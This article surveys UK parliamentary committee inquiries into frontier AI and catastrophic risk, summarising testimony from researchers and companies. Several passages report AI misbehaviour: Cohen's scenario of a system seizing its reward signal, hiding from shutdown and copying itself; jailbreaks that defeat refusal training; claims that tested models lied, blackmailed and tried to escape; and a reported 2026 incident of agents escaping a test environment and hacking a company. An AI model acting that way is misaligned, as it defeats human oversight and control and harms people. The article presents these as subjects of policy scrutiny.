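# UK parliamentary committee inquiries into frontier AI and catastrophic risk

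## How committee inquiries work, and the policy they examined

Since 2022 several committees of the UK Parliament have investigated whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. Four inquiries account for most of this work. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began the earliest in October 2022 and published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), and a final report in May 2024. Between those two reports, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), on the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) in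 November. In 2024 the Lords communications committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated, but in 2026 the business committee wrote that the most capable models were advancing faster than "our ability to manage the risks".

### Select committees and their powers

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, or of peers (members of the unelected House of Lords), that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes a report with recommendations. Most Commons select committees shadow one government department. The science committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the business committee does the same for the business department. Lords committees tend to follow subjects. The Lords communications committee, for example, covers the media, digital and creative industries. Joint committees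 have members from both Houses. One of them, the human rights committee, can examine human rights questions anywhere in government.

The governing party held most of the seats on both Commons committees. Six of the eleven MPs on the science committee in 2023 were Conservatives, and seven of the eleven on the business committee in November 2026 were Labour. MPs from the ministers' own party therefore supported, or at least accepted, any criticism of ministers in either report.

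Departmental committees can "send for persons, papers and records", a power that the House of Commons delegates to them. They can use it to compel anyone within the UK to attend except the Crown, MPs and peers, White explains in *In contempt?*, an article for the Institute for Government, a think tank. White adds that committees can only invite ministers, including the Prime Minister, because they count as representatives of the Crown. Whether a committee can force a witness to answer is less clear. White writes that it can, but the Commons Committee of Privileges, which deals with contempt of Parliament, treated a power to require answers as a new one and did not ask for it when it drew up reforms. The committee's plans were described as "deliberately minimalist" at a hearing on those reforms, according to a House of Commons transcript.

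Committees have weak powers to enforce their orders. If a witness defies a formal order, the committee can ask the whole House to order attendance, and a witness who still refuses risks a finding of contempt and a formal admonishment, according to *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* in Solicitors Journal. Parliament's power to fine or imprison survives only in theory. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* gives two examples. In 2016 the Commons admonished two people who had deliberately misled a committee. Later Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the referendum on EU membership, declined an invitation to an inquiry into fake news and then refused a formal order to attend. The Committee of Privileges went on to draft a bill to make ignoring a summons a criminal offence, as summarised in Equally Ours' *Committee of Privileges report*.

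The territorial limit matters most for inquiries into advanced AI, since companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Committees rely on invitations and publicity instead of compulsion. In September 2026 the business committee published its letters to four companies (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026), and three weeks later each company sent a policy executive. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith. On White's account, the committee could not have compelled him to attend because he is a peer, even though he was within the territorial limit.

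### From the call for evidence to the government response

An inquiry usually opens with a call for evidence, a list of questions that anyone may answer in writing. The Lords communications committee's call ran from July to September 2023, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, by the trade association techUK. The committee publishes the submissions it accepts as written evidence. It also chooses people to question in person, and their answers are the oral evidence. Every question in the published transcript has a number, so a report can cite the exact exchange behind a claim and readers can check what the witness said.

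Some committees appoint a specialist adviser too. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised the Lords communications committee, and Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, advised the human rights committee. The Lords committee also visited Google and held roundtables with smaller businesses.

The members then agree the text of the report at a formal meeting, and the committee may publish it days or weeks later. The business committee agreed its report on 10 November 2026 and published it eight days later, while the Commons science committee agreed its interim report on 19 July 2023 and published it on 31 August. The chair leads the questioning and speaks for the committee in public. For example, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Alex Sobel MP speaking as chair of the human rights committee.

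The Government normally has two months to reply in writing, though the deadline is not strict. It has to answer each recommendation but need not accept any of them. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, UK Parliament's page for the Commons science inquiry, lists the response to the interim report under 16 November 2023, eleven weeks after the report. A Lords report may also be debated in the chamber. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords communications committee, opened the debate on that report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after it was published.

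The business committee departed from this pattern. It opened its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October 2026 and, as it explained in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), planned calls for evidence on particular questions instead of one general call. It plans to keep the inquiry open and publish reports as it proceeds. Its first report came five weeks after the hearing, though the committee could also draw on evidence from an earlier inquiry, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), in which three ministers had answered questions in July.

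Committees can also work outside an inquiry. After AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish her letter and his reply.

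| Inquiry | Dates | Chair | Question asked | Evidence | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons science committee | 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024 | Greg Clark MP | What effect does AI have on society and the economy, should the UK regulate it and how, and are the Government's proposals adequate? | Over 100 written submissions and 24 oral witnesses by the interim report | Interim, 31 August 2023; final, 28 May 2024 |
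| Lords communications committee | 7 July 2023 to 21 November 2024 | Baroness Stowell of Beeston | How will large language models develop over three years, and what should the UK do? | 41 witnesses and over 900 pages of written evidence | 2 February 2024 |
| Human rights committee | Opened July 2025 | Alex Sobel MP, at publication | Does existing law protect human rights sufficiently where AI is concerned? | Over 70 written submissions and ten oral sessions | 14 September 2026 |
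| Business committee | Opened 13 October 2026, still open | Liam Byrne MP | What new risks does AI bring, and what rules does the UK need? | Eleven witnesses announced for the opening hearing, plus evidence from the workforce inquiry | First report, 18 November 2026 |

The counts are in different units, so they give only a rough idea of which inquiry heard the most evidence. The wording of the inquiries' questions is more informative. None of the four committees set out to estimate the chance of human extinction. The Commons science committee began its inquiry before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and considered AI in general. The Lords communications committee chose a three-year horizon, which left little room for dangers that might take a decade to arrive.

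Other committees had already examined AI. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in the 2017–19 session, and another Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, on AI in weapon systems, in the 2023–24 session. The human rights committee also acknowledged work by the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee.

### The terms

The Lords communications committee found "little consistency in terms or methods across the literature" on AI risk, and some of the disagreement among witnesses arises because they use terms differently.

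A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a sequence, which lets it write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier AI when the Lords committee reported in early 2024 no longer does, so a statement about the dangers of frontier AI needs a date. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and its developer cannot take it back after release.

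Two further terms refer to systems that people expect or fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work about as well as people do. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all of it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), calls superintelligence hypothetical and notes separate disputes over whether it is possible and whether anyone could control it.

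Harms differ in timing and scale. Near-term harms are those caused by existing or imminent systems, such as fraud, discrimination, child sexual abuse imagery or cyber attacks. For catastrophic risk, the Lords communications committee took its threshold from the Government's National Risk Register, which grades emergencies on five levels, starting at a single death. The highest level, "catastrophic", means more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds.

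Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The Lords committee was right to treat it separately from the five levels, since 1,000 deaths and the death of everyone alive differ by a factor of about eight million. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted attack could kill several thousand people in Britain believes in catastrophic risk as the five-level scale defines it, but may still regard talk of extinction as fantasy.

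Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is one route to catastrophe. A terrorist could also cause one by making a pathogen with a model that does exactly what its user wants, and a system that escapes its operators' control might do only minor damage. The distinction matters for policy because restricting who may use a model does little about a model that its operators cannot control.

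### The policy under examination

The policy the first two inquiries examined dates from 29 March 2023, when the Government presented a white paper (a formal statement of policy) to Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed no new AI regulator and, initially, no new legislation. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own sectors: AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; their workings should be suitably open and explainable; they should treat people fairly; someone should be accountable for them; and people should be able to contest a harmful outcome and obtain redress.

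The principles had no legal force. When parliamentary time allowed, the Government expected to place a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them, but said it would drop that plan if the system worked without the duty.

Ministers argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances, and that regulators knew their own sectors best. General-purpose models fit this approach badly, and the white paper acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. To address this, the government proposed a set of central functions, one of which would identify and monitor risks that cut across sectors.

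That function was to watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, including an existential threat from AGI and biological security risks from AI. The passage gives no estimate of the probability and no reason for calling it low. A few lines later, the Government says that a pro-innovation approach involves "tolerating a certain degree of risk". So in March 2023 ministers acknowledged a possible existential threat and assigned a team to monitor it, but gave no one new powers over the companies that might create it.

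The UK hosted an international meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries attending issued the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and the Government published a paper introducing the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the second. The Lords communications committee later cited both documents among its examples of inconsistent terminology. Rough describes AISI as the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. The Government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests new models before and after release but is not a regulator. It relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, which, as the business committee points out, does not guarantee access to a model before release.

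Labour came to power in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Rough writes that the Government had not introduced legislation on the subject by October 2026.

Responsibility for AI within government did change in 2026. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July and broke up DSIT. Responsibility for AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, where a new AI Taskforce was to drive overall strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, took a post in both departments and became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*.

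The reorganisation also changed the committees, because Commons committees follow departments. The Business and Trade Committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, with innovation and science added to its remit, but AISI now belongs to a department that the committee does not shadow. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) therefore lists AISI's director as a witness for the October hearing, along with the most senior official of the Cabinet Office and a director general from the business department.

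## What independent researchers told the committees

The Commons science committee began its public hearings on 25 January 2023 with two researchers from the University of Oxford. Maike Osborne was a professor of machine learning who had co-founded an AI company, Mind Foundry. The parliamentary transcript gives her first name as Michael, but her college uses Maike in *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI*. Michael Cohen was a doctoral student in engineering science who worked on the dangers of very capable AI.

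### Why an advanced AI might kill everyone

Tracey Crouch MP asked Cohen what risks AI posed to its users and to people who encounter it in everyday life. He replied that superhuman AI brought a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". By "superhuman" he meant better than people at almost any task.

His reasoning, in the transcript published by UK Parliament, starts from the way developers train AI systems over long periods. The system receives a signal when it does well and learns to act in ways that bring more of that signal. Cohen likened this to training a dog with treats. The dog does what its owner wants while that is the only way to get a treat, but a dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself. A bear would probably take the treats by force. From there the argument runs in four steps:

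1. Training produces a system that pursues the feedback itself, whatever its developers meant the feedback to encourage.
2. While the system is weak, it can get the feedback only by doing what people want, so it behaves well.
3. Once the system can seize control of the feedback, seizing it pays better than obeying. Gaining power is then, in Cohen's words, "what its algorithm tells it to do".
4. People might take control back, so the system directs as much energy as it can to securing its hold. That leaves none for them.

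This can happen even if the system does not hate anyone or malfunction. If weak systems behave well only because they have no alternative, their good behaviour is poor evidence of what a strong one would do. Cohen therefore told MPs that running a system through a series of tests would not help much if the worry was something truly catastrophic.

Cohen did not think the argument applied to all AI. He saw no reason to expect this outcome from systems that only predict. An AI trained to imitate a person, for example, would be no more likely to take over the world than that person. He saw the danger in systems that plan. *Michael Cohen*, his statement for the Future of Life Institute (a research funder and campaign group), makes an even narrower claim. It concerns advanced agents that plan over the long term in an environment they do not fully know, and that developers have built "without special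 design choices" to prevent the problem. He wrote that such agents would probably tamper with any physical system that informs them about their goal.

Cohen told the committee that "AI" was the wrong concept for a law, since nobody agreed on its meaning. He proposed that Parliament instead restrict only "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". Regulators would examine the algorithm's design and would not need to understand the trained model, which even its developers find hard to interpret. Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said but preferred to govern AI application by application, which is closer to what the Government proposed two months later.

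Some MPs were unconvinced. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that they could with the systems of the time, but said that a system much cleverer than people would presumably avoid raising suspicion while they could still turn it off, and might copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and changed the subject. Aaron Bell compared the scenario to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might accidentally end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at the CERN worry and found nothing in it, but had become more concerned about AI as they studied it more closely.

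Cohen thought the hardest part to accept was that an artificial system could outwit people in world politics as it already did in simple games. Osborne had explained a few minutes earlier that success in games is a poor guide to performance elsewhere, because the rules are explicit, data is plentiful, and the players can usually see everything that matters. Cohen replied to doubts about progress by saying that people once denied that heavy machines could fly "while birds were flying around them", and that human beings are a working example of intelligence. This is a good argument that superhuman AI is possible, but it does not show that anyone will build it soon or in a dangerous way.

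Osborne also called the bleak scenario realistic. AI was an attempt to bottle the quality that had let humans change the face of the earth, Osborne said, and if it succeeded it would pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. Osborne saw the underlying problem as the gap between the goals people state and what they want, and gave the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. The story was part of Osborne's answer to a question from Dawn Butler MP about bias, so on this account a discriminatory hiring tool and a system that kills everyone could go wrong for similar reasons.

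She also described the AI of January 2023 as "very far from human-level intelligence". She said that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster, a puzzle almost any child could solve. She warned against treating AI as a magical future solution to present problems, and suggested that the committee consider a ban on police use of facial recognition.

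### The button on Mars and the nuclear comparison

Bell asked whether regulation could work, since it would have to be global and nobody would be forced to comply. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that in fact killed everyone when pressed. If every country understood what the button did, he said, none would race to reach it. He thought governments that shared an understanding of the risk could agree to prohibit the dangerous designs and still gain enormous economic value from safer algorithms.

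Osborne drew hope from the control of nuclear weapons, which countries had been "pretty good at regulating" for several decades despite the advantage that using them successfully might bring. Governments might adopt similar controls on advanced AI if they came to see it as comparably dangerous. For the moment, Osborne saw a massive arms race, both between the United States and China and among technology companies. Osborne considered the race between states a literal arms race, because AI can guide drones and interpret satellite images, and said Google had publicly said it was willing to accept more risk when releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI. Osborne advised adopting the precautionary principle and playing for time.

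The two comparisons rest on different incentives. A country can own nuclear weapons for decades and benefit from them, so others have to restrain it with treaties, inspections and the threat of retaliation. In Cohen's example, the country that presses the button dies with everyone else, so self-interest should be enough to stop it. But this works only if its leaders believe the warning. A government that sees a small chance of disaster and a large chance of dominance might press the button anyway, especially if it expects a rival to press it first. Cohen's solution therefore depends on broad scientific agreement about the danger, and evidence the Lords heard later that year shows that researchers had not reached it.

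The committee also received a written submission from Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange. Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks. According to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the submission recommended that the UK surround its regulators with a wider set of institutions that could supply expertise and find gaps in the rules. It also said the UK should consider that extreme risks may need cross-sector regulation that anticipates harm, particularly as AI becomes more capable, and should work with other countries on shared risks.

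These requests are more modest than Cohen's. They do not depend on his account of how training goes wrong, and someone who doubted that AI could cause extinction might still want regulators to have more expertise. Of these requests, the call for anticipatory rules was the least compatible with the white paper's reliance on existing regulators.

### Large language models as a piece of the puzzle

On 19 September 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked two computer scientists, Phil Blunsom and Stuart Russell, whether large language models presented a limited risk or an existential one. Blunsom was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist at Cohere, which builds and sells such models. Russell was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Their answers, in the hearing transcript in the committee's *Large language models* (2023), were closer to each other than the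 two options in the question suggested.

Blunsom classed large language models as a limited risk. He did not see a strong existential risk from them that would require a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about the models as they then existed. He thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were a piece of the puzzle, and that researchers were still working out where it fitted.

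Russell thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. For a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, that many steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People solve this problem by planning at several levels. They decide to attend a committee meeting, and only later which foot to move first. Russell said an AI that learned to do the same would be far more useful, and far more dangerous if it used the ability against human interests. Many research groups were working on what was missing and making rapid progress.

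A language model learns by predicting text, which puts it on the safe side of Cohen's distinction between predicting and planning. If researchers succeed in adding long-term planning to such models, they will no longer be on the safe side.

Russell described two ways AI might end civilisation. In the first, which resembles Cohen's, a system pursues an objective that its designers specified badly and does something fatal to people in the process, such as using up the oxygen in the atmosphere. The second does not require a single superhuman mind. Russell feared that AI systems talking with hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. He compared this to simple learning algorithms that set prices in a market, which can learn to keep prices high together without communicating. He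 offered evidence for the behaviour of the pricing algorithms but none for the much longer chain of events from conversation to war.

Russell's evidence on existing safeguards was firmer because it came from experiments. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by correcting it whenever it answers one, which he compared to saying "bad dog" until it stops. Several groups, including his own, had found that this training could be defeated by placing an unintelligible string of characters before a question, or by a picture of the Eiffel Tower with changes invisible to the eye. He concluded that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should have been designing them to be safe from the start.

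Russell therefore wanted to shift the burden of proof to AI developers. They would have to show that their systems would not cross certain "red lines", just as a company that wants to build a nuclear power station has to show the regulator that its design will almost never fail. He gave four examples of red lines: copying themselves, breaking into other computer systems, disclosing national secrets, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. A system that did any of these in testing would be barred from release, and one that did so afterwards would be recalled. Russell doubted that developers could guarantee even that a model would not copy itself. He saw that as a reason for the rule, because the rule would force them to design systems they could understand and control. He also asked for a regulatory agency and a law requiring AI systems to disclose that they are not human.

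Blunsom's recommendations dealt mainly with the present. He listed national security, crime, disinformation and cloned voices among the main risks, and said that people should not rely on AI where a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as in medicine or predictive policing. He wanted sector regulators to have more expertise, perhaps lent by a central body, and the public to learn not to trust every video. Russell shared several of these concerns and ranked disinformation first among the immediate risks. They disagreed about whether a regulator should wait for evidence that a model is dangerous or require evidence that it is safe, and the answer depends on how dangerous the next few generations of models might be.

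### Power and dependence

Other academics told the Lords that the greatest danger lay with the people who own and use the technology. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had worked at Amazon, spoke at the inquiry's opening hearing on 12 September 2023. In the transcript, also part of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), he compares software engineers to the scribes of the ancient world, a small group with great power because few others could write. He worried that large technology companies would persuade governments to write rules that protected them from competitors. He said it would be "autocracy by the back door" if those companies ended up in control.

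Lawrence was also uncomfortable with the term artificial intelligence. He described a large language model as a "human analogue machine", which reconstructs human conversation from an enormous amount of human writing. He said there was "no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate", and that human intelligence was only one form among others. He was explaining why earlier approaches to AI had failed, not replying to Cohen or Russell. But if he is right, the idea of an AI that surpasses people at almost everything may be confused. He did not develop the point, and it does not remove the risk, since a system could do great harm by surpassing people at only a few things, such as persuasion and hacking.

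He thought the internet was changing from a mostly reliable source with some misinformation into a mostly unreliable one with some trustworthy information. He expected people to respond by relying more on publishers and authors willing to stand by what they had written. He said AI should be judged by whether it strengthens people's decisions or replaces them where the consequences are serious.

Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the same hearing that the short-term risks that most concerned her were mass disinformation, rapid effects on jobs and large-scale cyber attacks. She supported regulation by sector but worried about the time available. Parliament took 12 years to legislate on embryology, from the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978 to the Act of 1990, and she did not think it would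 have that long for AI.

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing, said in written evidence reported by Computer Weekly that the greatest risk was the belief that language models could solve structural problems in the economy and in public services such as welfare, education and healthcare. On that view, even a model that works as intended could do harm by distracting the state from the causes of those problems.

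The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report quoted two further critics who thought the Government had already given extreme risks too much attention. Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton, considered AI safety important but said that ministers had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". She feared that earlier plans for skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors were slipping. Her objection concerned ministers' use of time and money, and would apply even if Russell were right about superintelligence. The Open Data Institute, a research and advocacy body, wrote that the Bletchley summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of risk that big technology firms had largely shaped.

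### Eleven, and four or five

The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American academics by video on 17 December 2025. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, studies AI safety and cybersecurity. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, studies the effects of AI on work and education. The committee published the transcript before members or witnesses had had a chance to correct it.

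Sir Desmond Swayne MP asked the witnesses how concerned they were about superintelligent AI on a scale of one to ten. He had just received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky that argues against building superintelligence. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven". Mollick put himself at "a four or a five", but urged the committee not to let his five discourage it from "listening to the 11s".

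Yampolskiy said that no leading company had published a peer-reviewed paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence. He said existing systems had already lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail in tests, and that companies usually released the models anyway, with a report of these problems attached. He compared the gap in understanding between a superintelligent system and the cleverest people to the gap between humans and squirrels. He argued that the only defence was not to build such a system, because people could not anticipate what it might do.

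He relied on prediction markets for dates, and said they pointed to human-level ability between 2027 and 2030, depending on the definition of AGI. He expected such systems to speed up the development of better ones, and superintelligence to follow soon after. He considered a 90% chance reasonable, though the transcript does not make clear whether that figure covered superintelligence or only the automation of cognitive work. He also said that a technology can exist well before many people use it. He gave the example of video calls, which engineers developed in the 1970s but few people made until the smartphone.

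Mollick was more sceptical about superintelligence but did not dismiss it, and said he had no way to measure the risk. He expected a "jagged" general intelligence, excellent at some tasks but too weak at others to replace human workers completely. He thought large changes to work and education were certain, because companies and schools would need about ten years to absorb existing systems even if all development stopped that day.

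He also gave the committee a reason to distrust forecasts, including his own. In 2022 a group of the world's best forecasters put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and people in the field put it at 8%. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard. At the 2023 hearing, Osborne had described overestimates of AI progress. Elon Musk had been predicting self-driving cars within a year for about seven years, and in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had forecast that radiologists would soon be out of work. The record therefore supports wider margins of error than a figure of 90% allows.

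At the end of the hearing, Lord Dholakia asked each witness for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted the Government to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a threat to national security and to ban its development in the UK, with other countries joining if possible. Research could resume if someone found a way to control such a system indefinitely. He would still allow narrow tools, such as the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. He suggested that regulators could tell narrow tools from general systems by their training data, because a general system needs almost all available data, while a biological tool might need only DNA sequences. He admitted that this would at best delay the problem.

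Mollick asked for a body that could follow the most advanced models closely and make policy quickly. To show why speed mattered, he described GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experienced professionals each devised a typical task from their work. Other experts and AI models then did the tasks, which took the experts four to eight hours or more, and a third group judged the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. The judges preferred the work of the best model available in the summer of 2025 about 48% of the time. By December, as Mollick recalled, a newer model had passed 70%. He also recommended public investment in a few beneficial uses, especially AI tutors, so that private companies would not be the only ones developing them.

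Mollick's fast-moving body would watch for harms and respond as they appeared, because he thought that trying to anticipate them all could make matters worse. This suits AI companions or cheating in schools, where a government can learn from early mistakes, but not a disaster that leaves nobody to respond. Mollick said that existential risk was a separate conversation. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would prevent little harm if superintelligence is far off or impossible, and it might also stop useful research, depending on where the law draws the line.

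### LawZero and the patched roof

Four weeks later, on 14 January 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Iulian Serban, head of research and development at LawZero. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, founded this non-profit to build frontier systems differently. Its funding comes from philanthropic donations and government grants. The committee published this transcript in uncorrected form too, with the year wrongly given as 2025.

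Serban told the committee that a forthcoming report by Bengio and other researchers would set out four categories of risk:

- users who misuse AI on purpose, for example to make weapons or disinformation;
- systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, such as lying or flattering the user;
- leaks and theft of private data;
- social effects that build up over weeks or months, such as an unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot.

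The list has no separate category for extinction. Loss of control would fall under unintended behaviour, alongside faults that chatbot users already encounter. This grouping reflects LawZero's view that present and future dangers both arise because developers do not understand the systems they build and cannot predict what those systems will do.

Serban compared the problem to a leaking roof. A developer discovers that its model will explain how to make a bomb, and adds a rule against it. Users then ask for a film scene in which a character makes a bomb, with the chemicals and quantities, so the developer patches that hole too. But the roof is infinite, he said, because it consists of every conversation anyone could have with the model. Competition between countries made matters worse by rewarding quick patches over looking for the underlying fault. Russell had made much the same criticism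 to the Lords more than two years earlier.

LawZero's alternative is what it calls a scientist AI, a system that tries to understand the world but has no goals beyond its instructions. The idea is close to Cohen's distinction between systems that predict and systems that plan. LawZero had only just begun, and its first product, a guardrail to sit on top of other companies' models, was not yet available. Serban could therefore describe the intended guarantees but had no results to show.

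In the meantime, Serban wanted a law requiring independent audits. Auditors would examine the training data and the engineers' decisions, as well as testing the finished model from outside. Baroness Kennedy doubted that there were enough qualified people, but Serban was certain there were enough to start with the large companies. He argued that companies could not govern themselves, and described an engineer at a frontier company who had warned that a model was failing its tests, and whose manager told him to ignore them and release it. He named neither the engineer nor the company, so the story cannot be checked.

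### Where the witnesses disagree about facts

The question of timing is the easiest to compare, because several witnesses gave dates or ranges.

| Witness | Hearing | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Osborne | January 2023 | AI may match or far exceed people this century. For at least five years it is unlikely to compete with them in work such as leadership and negotiation. |
| Cohen | January 2023 | Superhuman AI is at least several years away. There is a small chance of it within five years, and a chance that it takes another 60. |
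| Russell | September 2023 | Some colleagues think there may be as little as five years to prepare. He expects longer, but is not certain that it will take more than 20. |
| Yampolskiy | December 2025 | Human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and superintelligence soon after. |
| Mollick | December 2025 | Uneven general intelligence is most likely. He has no estimate for superintelligence. |

Cohen's range, from about 2028 to the 2080s, includes most of Yampolskiy's, but Cohen gave the early dates a small chance while Yampolskiy strongly favoured them. The two hearings were almost three years apart, and AI advanced a great deal in that time, so newer information may explain some of the difference. Osborne and Cohen both thought that uncertainty was a reason to prepare early. Cohen said "we are out of luck" if superhuman AI comes soon and nobody has prepared.

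The researchers most worried about extinction disagree over whether anyone can make very capable AI safe. Cohen thought a ban on certain algorithms would leave an enormous range of safe and valuable ones. Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, which makes sense only if some systems could eventually meet that standard. Serban's organisation is trying to build such a system. Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could do so in the time available and would prohibit the attempt. A committee persuaded that the danger was real would still have had to choose between regulating the design of advanced AI and forbidding it.

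Mollick presented his dispute with Yampolskiy as one of priorities, and much of it looks that way, but his priorities rest partly on a judgement of fact. He asked the committee to be "ambidextrous" and deal with present and future harms together. If he came to believe that superintelligence was likely by the early 2030s and that nobody could control it, recommending a body that responds to harms after they occur would no longer be adequate. The same goes for Blunsom, who accepted that AI might pose existential risks of various kinds but did not see a strong one from language models.

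Hall, Lawrence and McQuillan also differ from the more alarmed witnesses in that new evidence about superintelligence would not answer their questions about who owns AI, who benefits from it and what governments neglect while they attend to it. A government cannot always address both sets of concerns at once. For example, if it restricts the most powerful models to a few companies that it can supervise closely, it may reduce the risk of misuse or loss of control, but it also concentrates power in the way Lawrence feared.

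## What AI companies and their former staff told the committees

AI companies gave evidence to all four inquiries. A company may call AI dangerous without asking for strict rules, or ask for rules for commercial reasons, so its views on risk and regulation need separate treatment. The company witnesses below, among others, appear in transcripts and witness lists from UK Parliament, the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

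| Hearing | Committee | Company witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | Commons science | Manish Patel, Jiva.ai |
| 22 February 2023 | Commons science | Jen Gennai, Google; Hugh Milward, Microsoft UK; Adrian Joseph, BT |
| 12 September 2023 | Lords communications | Ben Brooks, Stability AI |
| 19 September 2023 | Lords communications | Phil Blunsom, Cohere |
| 8 November 2023 | Lords communications | Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face; Moez Draief, Mozilla.ai |
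| 14 January 2026 | Human rights | James Drayson, Locai Labs |
| 25 February 2026 | Human rights | Rob Sherman, Meta; Ginny Badanes, Microsoft |
| 13 October 2026 | Business | Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI; Owen Larter, Google DeepMind; Rob Sherman, Meta |

### Open and closed models in 2023

Some of the companies that spoke to the Lords depended on models that anyone can download. Stability AI was best known for releasing an image generator this way, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI instead kept its leading models on its own computers and sold access to them. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee saw a "major race emerging" between open and closed developers, each wanting rules that suited it. The committee warned ministers against letting companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

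Closed and open AI developers have commercial reasons to stress different dangers. A closed developer gains if governments restrict downloadable models for fear that terrorists will misuse them, while an open developer gains if governments worry more about a few companies controlling the technology. Both dangers may be real, but a company's warning about how its competitors release their models is weak evidence of either.

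Solaiman stressed disclosure and transparency in assessing risk, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Openness suited her employer, but there is also a good independent argument for it, because researchers can examine a downloaded model without its developer's permission. Russell's proposal to recall any system that crossed a red line would fail for open-weight models, however, so testing them before release would matter even more.

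Blunsom's opinion that language models posed no strong existential risk suited his employer, Cohere, which sells them. But Russell, who wanted much tougher rules, largely agreed with him about the models of 2023.

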